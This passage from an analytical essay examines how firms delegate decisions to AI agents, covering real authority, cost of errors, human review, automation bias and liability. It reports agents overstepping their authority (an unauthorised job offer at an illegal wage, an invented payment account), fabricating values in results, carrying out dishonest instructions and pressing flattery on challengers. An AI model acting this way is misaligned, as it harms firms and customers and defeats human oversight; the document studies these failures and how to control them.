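The subordinate effectively decides in a share (1 − *E*)*e* of cases, although his superior could have overruled him in every one. It makes sense for her to approve his proposal in those cases, since she would probably do worse by picking a project blindly.

If she gives him the formal right to decide, his favourite goes ahead whenever he is informed, and her average gain becomes *e*α*B* + (1 − *e*)*EB*. Her right to overrule him is therefore worth the difference between the two amounts, which is

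*Ee*(1 − α)*B*.

The same calculation works for software, even if the system has no interests of its own, if α measures how closely its recommendations match what the firm wants. Suppose the best option in each case is worth $100, α is 0.8, the system finds the relevant facts 90% of the time, and the manager looks into 10% of cases herself. The system effectively decides 81% of cases, and the manager's right to overrule it is worth only 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × $100 = $1.80 per case. If she looked into half of the cases, that right would be worth $9 per case, before deducting the cost of her time.

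If a manager always follows a recommender because she knows nothing else about the case, the recommender has real authority. But she may also approve every recommendation because she has checked each one and agreed, so a 100% approval rate does not prove that she has lost control. A firm can distinguish the two cases by including some deliberately bad recommendations and seeing whether she rejects them.

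Aghion and Tirole identify several conditions that shift real authority to the subordinate, including an overloaded boss and urgent decisions. Authority also shifts when the boss gets involved too late to investigate. Directors who get involved only when the annual report reaches them, for example, usually have to accept it. A manager who first hears of a case when the agent asks for approval is in a similar position.

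One reason for giving up formal authority applies poorly to software. A subordinate whom nobody can overrule has more incentive to look for good projects, because he knows he can carry them out. With a program, giving up the veto mainly saves the manager's time, because a program has no career to advance and the firm probably gains no extra effort from it.

### A system that only chooses what a manager sees

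Suppose a firm has 1,000 sales leads, and each morning an agent shows the sales manager ten of them. She can call any of the ten or none. This looks like very little delegation. At level 3 in Lui's *Sheridan's levels of autonomy*, the computer "narrows the selection down to a few". Mutlu's example of level 3 is a weekly Spotify playlist, which narrows millions of songs to 30.

The manager judges the ten leads she sees, so the firm has not delegated those decisions. But no person has judged the other 990, which the firm doesn't call that day. By the definition, it has delegated 990 decisions not to call, and some of them may matter more than her choice among the ten. For example, if the agent ranks leads by their chance of buying, a lead that probably won't buy but might place a very large order never reaches her, however well she chooses among the ten.

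Aghion and Tirole's model allows for this, because the subordinate chooses which of his findings to pass on before the boss decides. In their terms, the sales manager has formal authority over all 1,000 leads, but the agent has most of the real authority over which ones the firm ignores.

This definition of delegation is broad enough to include using an alphabetical list, which also keeps most names off the first page. A manager with time for ten calls will ignore 990 leads whichever list she uses, but how much she hands over depends on how the list is made. She hands over hardly anything with an alphabetical list, because she can see how it leaves people out and can start at the other end. She also hands over little if she asks for the ten largest expected orders and the program calculates them from figures she trusts. She hands over more if she asks for the ten "most promising" leads, because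 the agent has to decide what "promising" means and she sees only the result.

She can regain some control by having the program show eight of the agent's choices and two random leads from the remaining 992, without marking which are which. Over a few months she would see a sample of what the agent leaves out.

### Speed, volume, consistency and cost

Some decisions must be made faster than a person can make them. *Choose the Right Point On the Automation Spectrum* gives the example of selecting an advertisement for a web page within 100 milliseconds. No employee can approve the choice in that time, so the firm has to delegate it or not show the advertisement. But most business decisions can wait, and someone can usually approve a refund or a new supplier the next day. Even for fast decisions, people can set limits beforehand, such as how much of a holding an agent may sell in response to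 an unconfirmed news report.

For many firms, volume is a stronger reason to delegate. If a retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a day and each takes three minutes to judge, the work takes 500 hours a day and needs more than 60 full-time employees. Watching an agent closely can also be too much work for people. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, could read almost every customer conversation with its AI-run vending machines in 2025. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it could not keep reading all of the models' reasoning and tool calls as well, so it used other language models to watch them.

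Even with a high volume of requests, the retailer could let the agent settle ordinary ones and send unusual ones to staff. This works only if the agent or the surrounding program can recognise an unusual request, and language models often fail to detect that a question is poorly defined. A fixed rule, such as sending every refund above $500 to a person, is cruder but doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

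Supporters of delegation also argue that a program treats like cases alike, whereas two clerks may treat the same customer differently. A fixed formula is consistent in this way, but a language model is less so, because it can decide the same case differently from one run to the next, as in Wang's backtests. Agents that work for months can also lose track of their own rules.

The last argument for delegation is that an automated answer usually costs much less than an employee's time. To see whether delegation saves money, a firm also has to count the cost of the agent's mistakes, of supervising it and of running it all day.

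### Incomplete instructions

An organisation can't write down everything it wants from an agent. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares this problem to contracts between people, which are usually incomplete because they don't specify what the parties should do in every situation. Similarly, an AI system's reward function, the numerical goal its designers give it, differs from what the designers, users and other affected people value.

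Suppose a firm tells an agent to reduce the cost of refunds. The agent could catch fraudulent claims, but it could also refuse valid ones, make the form harder to complete, or talk customers into accepting vouchers. If the firm forbids those last three methods, the agent may find another that the firm did not foresee.

Firms already delegate to employees whose contracts are as incomplete as the instructions given to AI systems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that this works because laws and social expectations outside the contract also guide employees. An employee told to cut refunds, for example, also understands the law and what customers and colleagues will tolerate. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building AI systems that can connect their instructions to these laws and expectations as people do.

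Language models have weakened the objection since 2018, because they learn a lot about laws and customs from their training text. But they do not always apply what they have learned. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI agent that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. When an employee reported shoplifting, the agent tried to hire them as a security guard for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's legal minimum. The model had probably encountered the minimum wage many times in training, so it more likely failed to use the information than lacked it.

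Vague instructions can also appeal to people who want to benefit from dishonesty without asking for it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues had participants report the results of die rolls, with higher numbers earning more money. When people reported the results themselves, about 95% were honest. When they gave a machine explicit rules for what to report, about 75% were honest. When they only set a general goal, on a scale between accuracy and profit, 12% to 16% chose full honesty.

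The third group could move the control towards profit and leave the rest to the machine, without ever telling it to lie. In further experiments, language models carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than human helpers did, and added safeguards reduced this but usually did not eliminate it. The stakes were small and nobody had a job or reputation to lose, so the percentages don't apply directly to firms. But a manager who tells an agent to "get the refund bill down, whatever works" can also benefit from dishonesty without asking for it. It would be safer to require her to write down which claims the agent may refuse.

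### Repeated errors and irreversible losses

A faulty agent can repeat one mistake across thousands of cases. If it handles 5,000 refund requests a day and misreads a rule that affects 2% of them, it gets 100 wrong every day. A clerk who misread the same rule would do much less damage before a colleague noticed. Software is easier to repair, though, because one correction can fix the rule for every future case, while a firm with 60 clerks would have to retrain each of them. But someone has to discover the mistake first, and an agent's wrong decisions may look as plausible as its correct ones.

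Some losses can't be reversed. A firm can restore a deleted record from a backup, but it can't make a customer forget an accusation of fraud. People make irreversible mistakes too, so this is a reason to treat such decisions differently rather than to reject delegation altogether. An agent could suspend an account while a person decides whether to close it. A delay also helps, because an email held for ten minutes before it is sent can be cancelled during that time. Both methods have drawbacks. For example, a customer whose account is suspended may go elsewhere.

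### When delegation pays

The following figures are invented. Suppose an agent makes the wrong decision in 2% of cases and a person in 1%. The person costs $15 a case, the agent costs almost nothing, and every error costs *L*. Delegating costs 0.02*L* per case on average, and using a person costs 0.01*L* + $15. Delegation is cheaper when

0.02*L* < 0.01*L* + 15,

or when *L* is less than $1,500. In general, if the machine's error rate is *m*, the person's is *h*, and the person costs *c* more per case than the machine, delegation pays while

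*L* < *c* / (*m* − *h*).

If the machine makes no more errors than the person, delegation saves money however much an error costs. The threshold is sensitive to small differences in error rates. If the machine's error rate were 1.5% instead of 2%, the threshold would double to $3,000. A firm that has tested its machine on only a few hundred cases can't measure the error rate precisely enough to know which threshold applies.

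Rare, very large losses can reverse the result. Suppose an ordinary error costs $500. Delegating then costs $10 per case and using a person costs $20, so the firm saves $10 per case. Now suppose that once in 50,000 cases the agent also makes a $1 million mistake that a person would have avoided, such as sending the whole customer list to a competitor. This adds an average of $1,000,000 / 50,000 = $20 per case. Delegating now costs $30 per case, $10 more than using a person.

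The firm would probably not find this out from its own records for a long time. There is about an 82% chance that no such loss occurs in the first 10,000 cases, in which case the accounts would show a saving of about $100,000. The agent breaks even if it causes a $1 million loss once in 100,000 cases. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than that, the firm would need about 300,000 cases without such a loss. If losing $1 million would bankrupt the firm, a favourable average would be a poor reason to take the risk.

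Limiting the size of an agent's actions is therefore often more useful than making the agent slightly more accurate. Suppose the $1 million loss came from a single mistaken payment, and the surrounding program blocked any unapproved payment above $5,000. The rare error would then cost at most $5,000, or ten cents per case on average, and delegation would again save the firm almost $10 a case. The cap would not stop the agent from sending out the customer list, because that action is not a payment.

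### Zillow's price estimates

The American property website Zillow found that errors in its estimates of home values could be expensive once it acted on them. It had long published these automatic estimates, and if one was wrong, an owner might complain, but Zillow lost no money on it. In 2018 the company started buying homes to renovate and resell, and in February 2021 it began to use its published estimates as initial cash offers for some homes.

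In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. In November it announced that it would close its home-buying programme and cut about a quarter of its staff. It also reduced the recorded value of its homes by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it expected to get back. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said house prices had been much harder to forecast than the company anticipated.

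Acting on estimates can turn harmless errors into losses, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose 100 homes are each worth $300,000, and a buyer's software estimates half of them at $285,000 and half at $315,000, so the average error is zero. If the buyer offers those amounts and only the 50 owners with high offers accept, it overpays by $15,000 on every home it buys, or $750,000 in total. Owners often know about a damp wall or noisy neighbour that the software missed, so they have a good idea of which offers are too high.

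These invented numbers illustrate one way such a programme can lose money, but not how much of Zillow's loss arose this way. The losses can't all be blamed on the estimates, because people at Zillow also inspected homes and set targets for growth, and press reports described a deliberate push to buy more homes by making higher offers.

### AI agents that run shops

Anthropic tested delegation in a shop where mistakes cost little. The shop lost money in its first phase, in 2025, when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set prices and negotiated with employees over the office chat. Workers from Andon Labs filled the shelves. One customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent said only that it would bear the offer in mind. Anthropic also reported that the agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and for a while told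 customers to send money to an account it had invented. An employee questioned the staff discount because almost all the customers were staff. The agent then announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including an inventory that always showed what each item had cost. It also made the agent check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic considers these required checks among the most useful changes, but because it changed several things at once, it can't say exactly how much each contributed.

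Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive and required the shopkeeper to get its approval for financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which offset much of the saving. The new agent refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. The two agents ran on the same model, and Anthropic found that they shared many weaknesses. Approval by a second agent doesn't make a decision any less delegated, because no person has judged the case.

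The agents still made mistakes that a cautious employee might have avoided. They nearly signed a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions in advance, which a 1958 American law prohibits. Few shopkeepers would have known about that law, but some might have asked a lawyer before accepting such an unusual deal. When Wall Street Journal reporters ran their own machine, they talked the agent into giving away all its stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

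In April 2026, Andon Labs let an agent called Luna open an ordinary shop in San Francisco. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000 and a credit card. The agent chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, and hired staff, whom Andon Labs formally employs.

In August the shop dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and news reports called it the first time an AI had fired a person. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) says that the agent's own staff handbook required a formal warning after three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days. The agent had lost track of the handbook and kept excusing the lateness. Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the rules and consider whether the worker was a good fit. According to Scottish Legal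 News' *And finally… misanthropic*, the agent first recommended a formal warning and agreed to dismissal only after a person prompted it further. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that people at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

The dismissal is therefore a poor example of delegation. A person noticed the problem, told the agent where to look and questioned its first answer, and people approved the result. Andon Labs had formal authority and, on this account, most of the real authority too. The company acknowledged it had to remind the agent to act. It also replayed the case with other models and said the most advanced ones would have reached the same decision. The replay is better evidence of what the models recommend when asked than of whether they would notice the problem unprompted.

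The shop's AI agent, Luna, may have made smaller decisions more independently. No person approved that week's orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards or the changes to the staff schedule, according to Luna in *On Running a Real Business*, a post on the shop's blog, but an agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence. A clerk quoted by Slashdot said it was almost as if he ran the shop and the AI had a checklist. He sometimes ignored its instructions when following them would have left the sales floor unattended, though he also called it a decent manager. Hiring may involve more delegation than firing, since Fortune (2026) reports that an Andon Labs agent independently advertised for a café worker, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers.

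By September the shop's $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and its sales were far below what the language model cost to run. If rent came out of that budget, five months of it would account for $37,500 of the $40,000 fall, so the fall is little evidence about the agent's buying decisions. There is also no human-managed shop to compare it with. The result is still some evidence against the claim that an agent is always the cheaper option.

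### Permissions the agent can't exceed

A firm can tell an agent what it may do without limiting what it can do. Anthropic gave its shopkeeper agent no access to a payment system, so it had to go through a person to buy anything. No similar limit stopped it from offering someone a job, which it did without permission. The LiveMACE trading trial and the 2026 incidents that the Bank of England mentioned both suggest that the danger grows when agents have more tools, and that written rules alone are a weak safeguard.

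Firms should therefore set the level of delegation in the surrounding program as well as in the prompt. If an agent may only recommend refunds, it should have no tool that can pay them. If it may pay up to $200, the payment system should reject $201 even when the agent gives a convincing reason. The limit should also apply to the total paid, because an agent that can't make one payment of $1,000 may be able to make five of $200. Firms also have to check indirect routes. An agent that can't send money but can edit suppliers' bank details can redirect the next payment that a person approves.

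## Whether human review catches the errors

An approval step stops an agent's mistake only if the approver notices it. In *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, by Dylan Walsh, the Harvard researcher Steven Randazzo recalls pharmaceutical executives who were not worried about unreliable AI because they had humans in the loop. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in the same industry, instead treats human review as a control that can itself fail, and calls for firms to test when the review happens and how well it works.

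### What a reviewer needs

Review can work if the reviewer sees the case, has evidence from outside the system, has time to use it, can judge it, and can refuse without penalty. A clerk who approves a refund after looking at a photograph of a broken lamp probably meets all five conditions. They are much harder to meet when an answer draws on thousands of records.

A manager asked to approve the agent's answer to Gruenbaum and colleagues' question about urgent support tickets would see only three percentages. These would look normal even if the agent had matched some tickets to the wrong customers. Invented figures can be just as hard to notice. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of agents on financial tasks, found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally mixed made-up values with valid results, and that only a detailed inspection would reveal them.

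Checking an agent's answer against the record it came from does little to help a reviewer catch errors. A manager who checked Dovewood Analytics' service credit against the contract record would find the same credit of 0 that the agent found and approve it, although a salesperson had promised more on a recorded call. Auditors found a similar problem when they examined agents' work for *FinancialAuditBench* (2026). Some agents read only the most obvious document, such as a schedule of shipping cutoffs, and concluded that the details they needed were unavailable. A reviewer who received only the schedule would have agreed, but the full shipping log contained those details.

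Listening to all 23 of Dovewood's calls would take more than 11 hours if each lasted half an hour. Agents also produce work faster than people can check it. In *FrontierFinance*, they drafted financial models about 20 times as fast as human analysts. At that speed, an agent would need one hour for a model that takes an analyst 20, so it could draft eight in a working day. A reviewer who spent four hours on each could check two. Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, says in the school's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that people who oversee algorithms also have many cases to review and a tight schedule.

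Reviewers' judgement matters more as models improve. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) had agents build financial spreadsheets. On the harder tasks, the spreadsheets were still complete and well structured, but the most accurate agent solved only 59% of the tasks. Some mistakes were mechanical, such as recording a payroll-tax payment as money coming in or including 45 loan payments instead of 46, and a patient reader could find them. But errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet accounted for only 13% of failed attempts by the Claude and GPT agents, compared with 47% for the weaker agents. Misreading the task or lacking professional judgement accounted for another 85% of the stronger agents' failures. Reviewers of the stronger agents will see fewer mechanical mistakes, but they need enough expertise to notice when a neat spreadsheet answers the wrong question or ignores standard practice.

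Whether a reviewer can refuse a recommendation without penalty depends on the employer. If a firm counts how many cases its staff close and asks for a written reason only when they refuse, approving is easier. If a reviewer refuses a correct recommendation, the customer has to wait and soon complains, whereas a wrong approval may come to light months later, when it may look like the software's fault.

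### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of commission, someone follows bad advice, for example by dropping a sound supplier because the system flagged it. In an error of omission, someone overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. Trained professionals also make such errors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system.

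*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on this tendency and proposes three causes. People prefer whatever takes the least mental effort, they overestimate the machine's powers of analysis, and they feel less responsible when a machine shares the task. People also monitor a machine poorly when they are doing other work at the same time, as most managers who approve an agent's actions are. Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in both experts and beginners, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it.

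Some of what looks like bias may be a sensible use of time. A check might take ten minutes of a manager's time and cost the firm $10. If the agent is wrong in 2% of cases, the check catches half of those errors, and each error costs $500, checking saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 = $5 per case, half the $10 cost. Checking would save the firm money only if an error cost more than $1,000. But few managers know these figures, and a manager who stops checking because the last hundred cases were fine may not notice when the agent gets worse.

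People can also trust a system too little. Frequent false alarms lead users to ignore it even when it is right. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also cites research on judges in Kentucky, who at first adjusted their decisions in response to a risk-scoring tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their old habits. An organisation therefore can't assume that its reviewers will defer to the system, or that their behaviour will stay the same.

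### What experiments have found

The broadest evidence comes from before agents were common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. To compare different tasks, the researchers used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

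*g* = (average score of one group − average score of the other) / standard deviation of the scores.

People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.23). For tasks that required a choice between fixed options, the second figure was −0.27.

The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was more accurate, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments in the analysis shows both patterns:

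| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a manager does when an agent asks for approval. Showing people an explanation or the AI's level of confidence did not significantly change how well the person and the AI performed together.

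A firm could therefore lose accuracy by having weaker judges approve a better agent's decisions. But an accuracy score usually counts all errors equally. A reviewer who wrongly overrules the agent on ten small refunds but stops one mistake that would have cost a million dollars lowers accuracy and saves the firm a lot of money. The experiments also used limited sets of options, which a business question may not have.

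Experiments with language models have mostly tested how people use advice, which is similar to review. In 2023 the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) gave its consultants a business problem chosen because GPT-4 would make mistakes on it. They received financial data and interview notes from an invented company and had to recommend ways to increase its revenue and profit (Fortune, 2023). The BCG Henderson Institute reports that consultants who used GPT-4 performed 23% worse than those who did not. Even participants whom the researchers had warned about wrong answers did not challenge the model's output.

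*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) describes an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. According to *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), each participant saw a recent price chart and privately forecast the price one month ahead. Some then discussed their forecasts with colleagues, while others consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts became less accurate. Those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate.

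The loss of accuracy is weaker evidence than it seems, because all the forecasts were about one share. If Nvidia's price had risen sharply that month, the optimists' forecasts would have been more accurate. The increase in confidence doesn't depend on what the price did, and it is more worrying for review because a confident manager has less reason to check.

Walsh describes another study, in which people did try to check the answers. In it, 72 BCG consultants used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment, and the researchers recorded all 4,339 prompts. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4's replies typically gave more statistics to support it. If they persisted, the replies added apologies and flattery but kept the same conclusion. The study shows why asking the model is a poor way to check its answers, and the researchers recommend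 checking them outside the chat. Walsh doesn't report how many consultants accepted a wrong recommendation, so it is unclear how often asking the model fails to catch an error. GPT-4 was an old model by 2026, and newer ones may respond differently.

It is uncertain how many errors a firm's own reviewers would catch. *MBABench-2.0*, *FrontierFinance* and *FinancialAuditBench* measure agents' errors, not how well people catch them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks. Participants who know they are supposed to find errors will probably look harder than a manager with 40 approvals waiting. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) found that nearly all the studies they reviewed measured whether people relied on an answer, but few measured whether people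 doubted it or tried to check it. Someone who accepts a wrong answer may never have doubted it, or may have checked it and missed the error, and these two failures need different remedies.

### Whether required oversight can make things worse

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 such policies and found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight expected of them. He argues that the policies can also do harm, because they legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them and let vendors and agencies avoid accountability.

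For example, a city may want to use a program that often accuses honest people of benefit fraud. When critics object, the city replies that a caseworker reviews every accusation. The city then goes ahead, and the caseworker takes the blame for the program's mistakes. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites research suggesting that keeping a person involved makes people more willing to use AI, but may also reduce accuracy.

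Green proposes instead that an agency should have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review the justification and the evidence before the system went into use.

The best evidence comes from a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines decisions by call workers who saw a computer's risk score for each report and decided whether to send it for investigation. A calculation error made some of the scores wrong. Workers sent about 30% of the cases with the lowest displayed scores for investigation, and only 66% of those with scores so high that not investigating required special approval. They were more likely to overrule a score when it was badly miscalculated, especially when it was too low. They corrected scores that were too high less consistently, mainly in the highest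 risk group.

These were real decisions, so they are better evidence than most laboratory tasks, and they refute the idea that people in such jobs always defer to the machine. But the workers had heard the call and could search administrative records, so they had evidence independent of the score. They also saw the low-scoring cases, which many firms would never show a reviewer. A manager who receives only an agent's summary has neither advantage. The hotline also fits Green's proposal better than it first appears to, because he wants an agency to have this sort of evidence before it relies on human oversight.

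### Review load and missed cases

In the earlier example, the system screened 1,000 companies and flagged 67, of which only 18 had a serious problem. If the firm screens that many companies every day and a reviewer spends 20 minutes on each flag, the reviews take 67 × 20 = 1,340 minutes, or about 22 hours a day. A reviewer who spends seven hours a day on this can check 21 flags, so the firm needs more than three full-time reviewers. A single reviewer would have about six minutes per flag.

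She also learns that most flags are false, which tempts her to reject them all unread. She would be right on 49 of the 67, or 73%. If 98% of an agent's payments are correct, a reviewer is tempted to approve them all unread, and would be right 98% of the time.

Adding reviewers would shorten the queue, but they would still see only the companies the system flags. The system missed two companies with serious problems, and both are among the 933 that nobody checks. The table compares the system alone with two kinds of reviewer.

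| | System alone | With a perfect reviewer | With a reviewer who is right about 90% of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound companies dropped | 49 | 0 | about 5 |
| Serious problems missed | 2 | 2 | about 4 |

The third column has more missed problems because the reviewer wrongly dismisses about two of the 18 correct flags. In general, if the system finds a share *d* of the real problems and the reviewer keeps a share *q* of the correct flags, together they find

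*d* × *q*,

which can't be more than *d*. With both at 90%, they find 81%. Approval therefore controls false alarms and cannot reduce misses. It can even increase them indirectly. If staff used to read the local news about suppliers themselves and stop because a system now does it, they no longer find the problems that the system overlooks.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

A firm can ask reviewers to decide before they see the machine's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites experiments in which this reduced over-reliance. But the reviewer then has to do the work the agent was supposed to save, so a firm could use the method only for large decisions and a random sample of small ones. For numerical questions, a version that takes less work is for a finance manager to write down the range she expects before she opens the agent's answer. If she expects service credits of 10% to 15%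 and the agent reports 0, she has a reason to look at the calls. This version needs a manager who knows the business, and it can't catch a wrong answer that falls inside her range.

Blanchard and colleagues found that displaying sources also reduced people's reliance on wrong answers, probably because it made checking easier. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, since an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* adds that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task from scratch.

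But a link to Dovewood's contract would only show the reviewer the same 0. When an answer is calculated from thousands of rows, it would probably be more useful to show the reviewer the query, the number of rows that failed to match and a few of those rows. If 400 of 3,000 tickets match no customer, the reviewer can start by checking those.

General warnings about AI errors have a poor record. In one study reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail worked better, and helped them detect errors in three different fields. A firm could tell its reviewers, for instance, that its agent often picks the wrong one of several similar renewal offers. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to enable awareness of automation bias, the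 tendency to rely too much on a system's output (see Laux and Ruschemeier, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). The evidence on warnings suggests that a general reminder about this bias would not achieve much.

Checking a sample of unflagged cases is the direct way to find problems the system has missed. Its value follows from arithmetic rather than from laboratory studies of how people behave, provided that the reviewers can recognise a problem when they see one. In the screening example, 20 random checks a day among the 933 unflagged companies would add nearly seven hours of work and directly catch only about 2% of the missed problems. Over 50 working days, though, the reviewers would make 1,000 checks and find about two missed problems on average. If they found ten, the firm would know that the system was missing far more than it had thought, and could change the system's instructions or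 lower the threshold for a flag.

A firm can test whether reviewers are really checking cases by planting known errors among them. A record of approvals and refusals can't show this, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out, because automatic approval can produce the same record as real review. If a firm plants 20 errors and a reviewer catches eight, her detection rate is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 61%. This is imprecise but enough to reject the assumption that she catches nearly everything. The errors have to be believable. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used errors that could plausibly arise from a misread task or incomplete reasoning, because an obvious mistake would not have required participants to think. The firm must also make sure that a planted error has no effect if the reviewer approves it.

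Sending only uncertain cases to people saves the most time, but it works only if the system tends to give its wrong answers lower confidence scores than its correct ones. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested one widely used language model that runs on users' own devices. The model's confident errors looked the same as its confident correct answers, and its confidence score did not separate them. With such a score, sending staff the 200 least confident of 1,000 answers would catch about a fifth of the errors, no more than sending a random 200.

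Asking that model the same question several times and comparing the answers revealed some of its errors. This is less promising for data agents, because Ma and colleagues found that agents tend to fail the same questions on nearly every attempt. A firm can instead use fixed rules to send staff every large payment, new supplier or irreversible action for review. These rules select the cases where a mistake would do the most harm, rather than those where the agent is most likely to be wrong.

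Another option is to use a second AI system as the reviewer. The researchers behind the BCG study recommend "judge agents" that criticise other systems' output. But in the English test in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models generally found fewer than half of the 198 known errors in 56 financial documents. Models that reasoned at length did much better than the same models without reasoning, so stronger systems may well improve on this. An automated reviewer that finds 45% of errors cheaply is still useful as a first pass, unless staff assume that the documents it has passed are correct. It can also overlook the same problems as the first system, which Anthropic found when it made one agent the manager of another in its shop.

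### Separating request, approval and payment

Finance departments have long used separation of duties as a partial remedy that doesn't require an especially alert reviewer. No single person can request a payment, approve it and send it, so an employee who invents a supplier needs a colleague's help to get any money. PYMNTS warns that an agent able to create suppliers, approve invoices and release payments would undo this protection, and reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside the AI system.

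The approval also has to apply to one exact payment. Suppose an agent requests $4,200 for a supplier. A separate program, which the agent can't change, shows an employee the amount, the recipient and the bank account, and records her approval of all three. Before sending the money, the payment system compares the payment with that record and refuses it if anything differs. Without this check, a misled agent could get approval for a genuine invoice and then change the account number. The approval should work only once, or the agent could pay the same invoice twice.

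Giving the three roles to three agents is a weaker safeguard than giving at least one role to a person. If all three agents run on the same model and read the same forged invoice, they may all accept it. A fixed program would suit the last role better than an agent, because comparing two account numbers requires no judgement and text in an invoice can't change how the program compares them.

These controls ensure that the firm sends the payment that the employee approved, but she can still approve a false invoice. To check the invoice, she can compare the amount with the original order, the goods with the delivery record, and the bank account with the one the supplier gave before the agent was involved. These records are independent of the agent, provided that it can't edit them. An employee who approves which customers to drop has no comparable record to check against. The firm can tie her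 approval to an exact list of names so that the agent can't add one later, but she still needs other evidence that the right names are on it.

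## Who answers for the decision

Software can't pay compensation, appear in court or lose its job, so when an agent's decision causes harm, a person or an organisation has to answer for it. If a bank buys an agent to decide on loan applications and the agent wrongly refuses a baker a loan, the bank and its supplier may have four kinds of responsibility between them.

| Responsibility | In the baker's case | Can it pass to the supplier? |
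|---|---|---|
| Choosing the system | The bank bought the agent, tested it and set its limits | Only shared: the supplier answers for what it built, the bank for choosing it |
| Using it in a case | The bank let the refusal take effect | Usually not, though a supplier whose output settles the matter may share it |
| Paying for the harm | The baker wants compensation | The cost can pass by contract, but the baker can still pursue any claim against the bank |
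| Giving reasons | The baker asks why | Only shared: the supplier may owe an explanation as well |

### What a firm can pass to its supplier

A bank remains responsible for choosing a system even if it can't see how the system works. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* acknowledges that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but still describes it as sound practice for the bank to validate the product and keep checking its results.

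The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who develop a system or put their name on it, from deployers, who use it, though one firm can be both. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says that a company with a chatbot under its own brand has a provider's duties, even if another company made the underlying model. Under Article 25, a bank that adapts a general-purpose agent to assess people's creditworthiness can also become its provider, because it has given the agent a high-risk purpose.

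Contracts can move the cost of harm between companies. Suppose an agent's mistakes leave a bank owing its customers $400,000, and the agent's supplier has agreed to reimburse the bank for at most $50,000. The bank must still pay its customers in full, so it bears at least $350,000 itself. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the bank bears the full $400,000.

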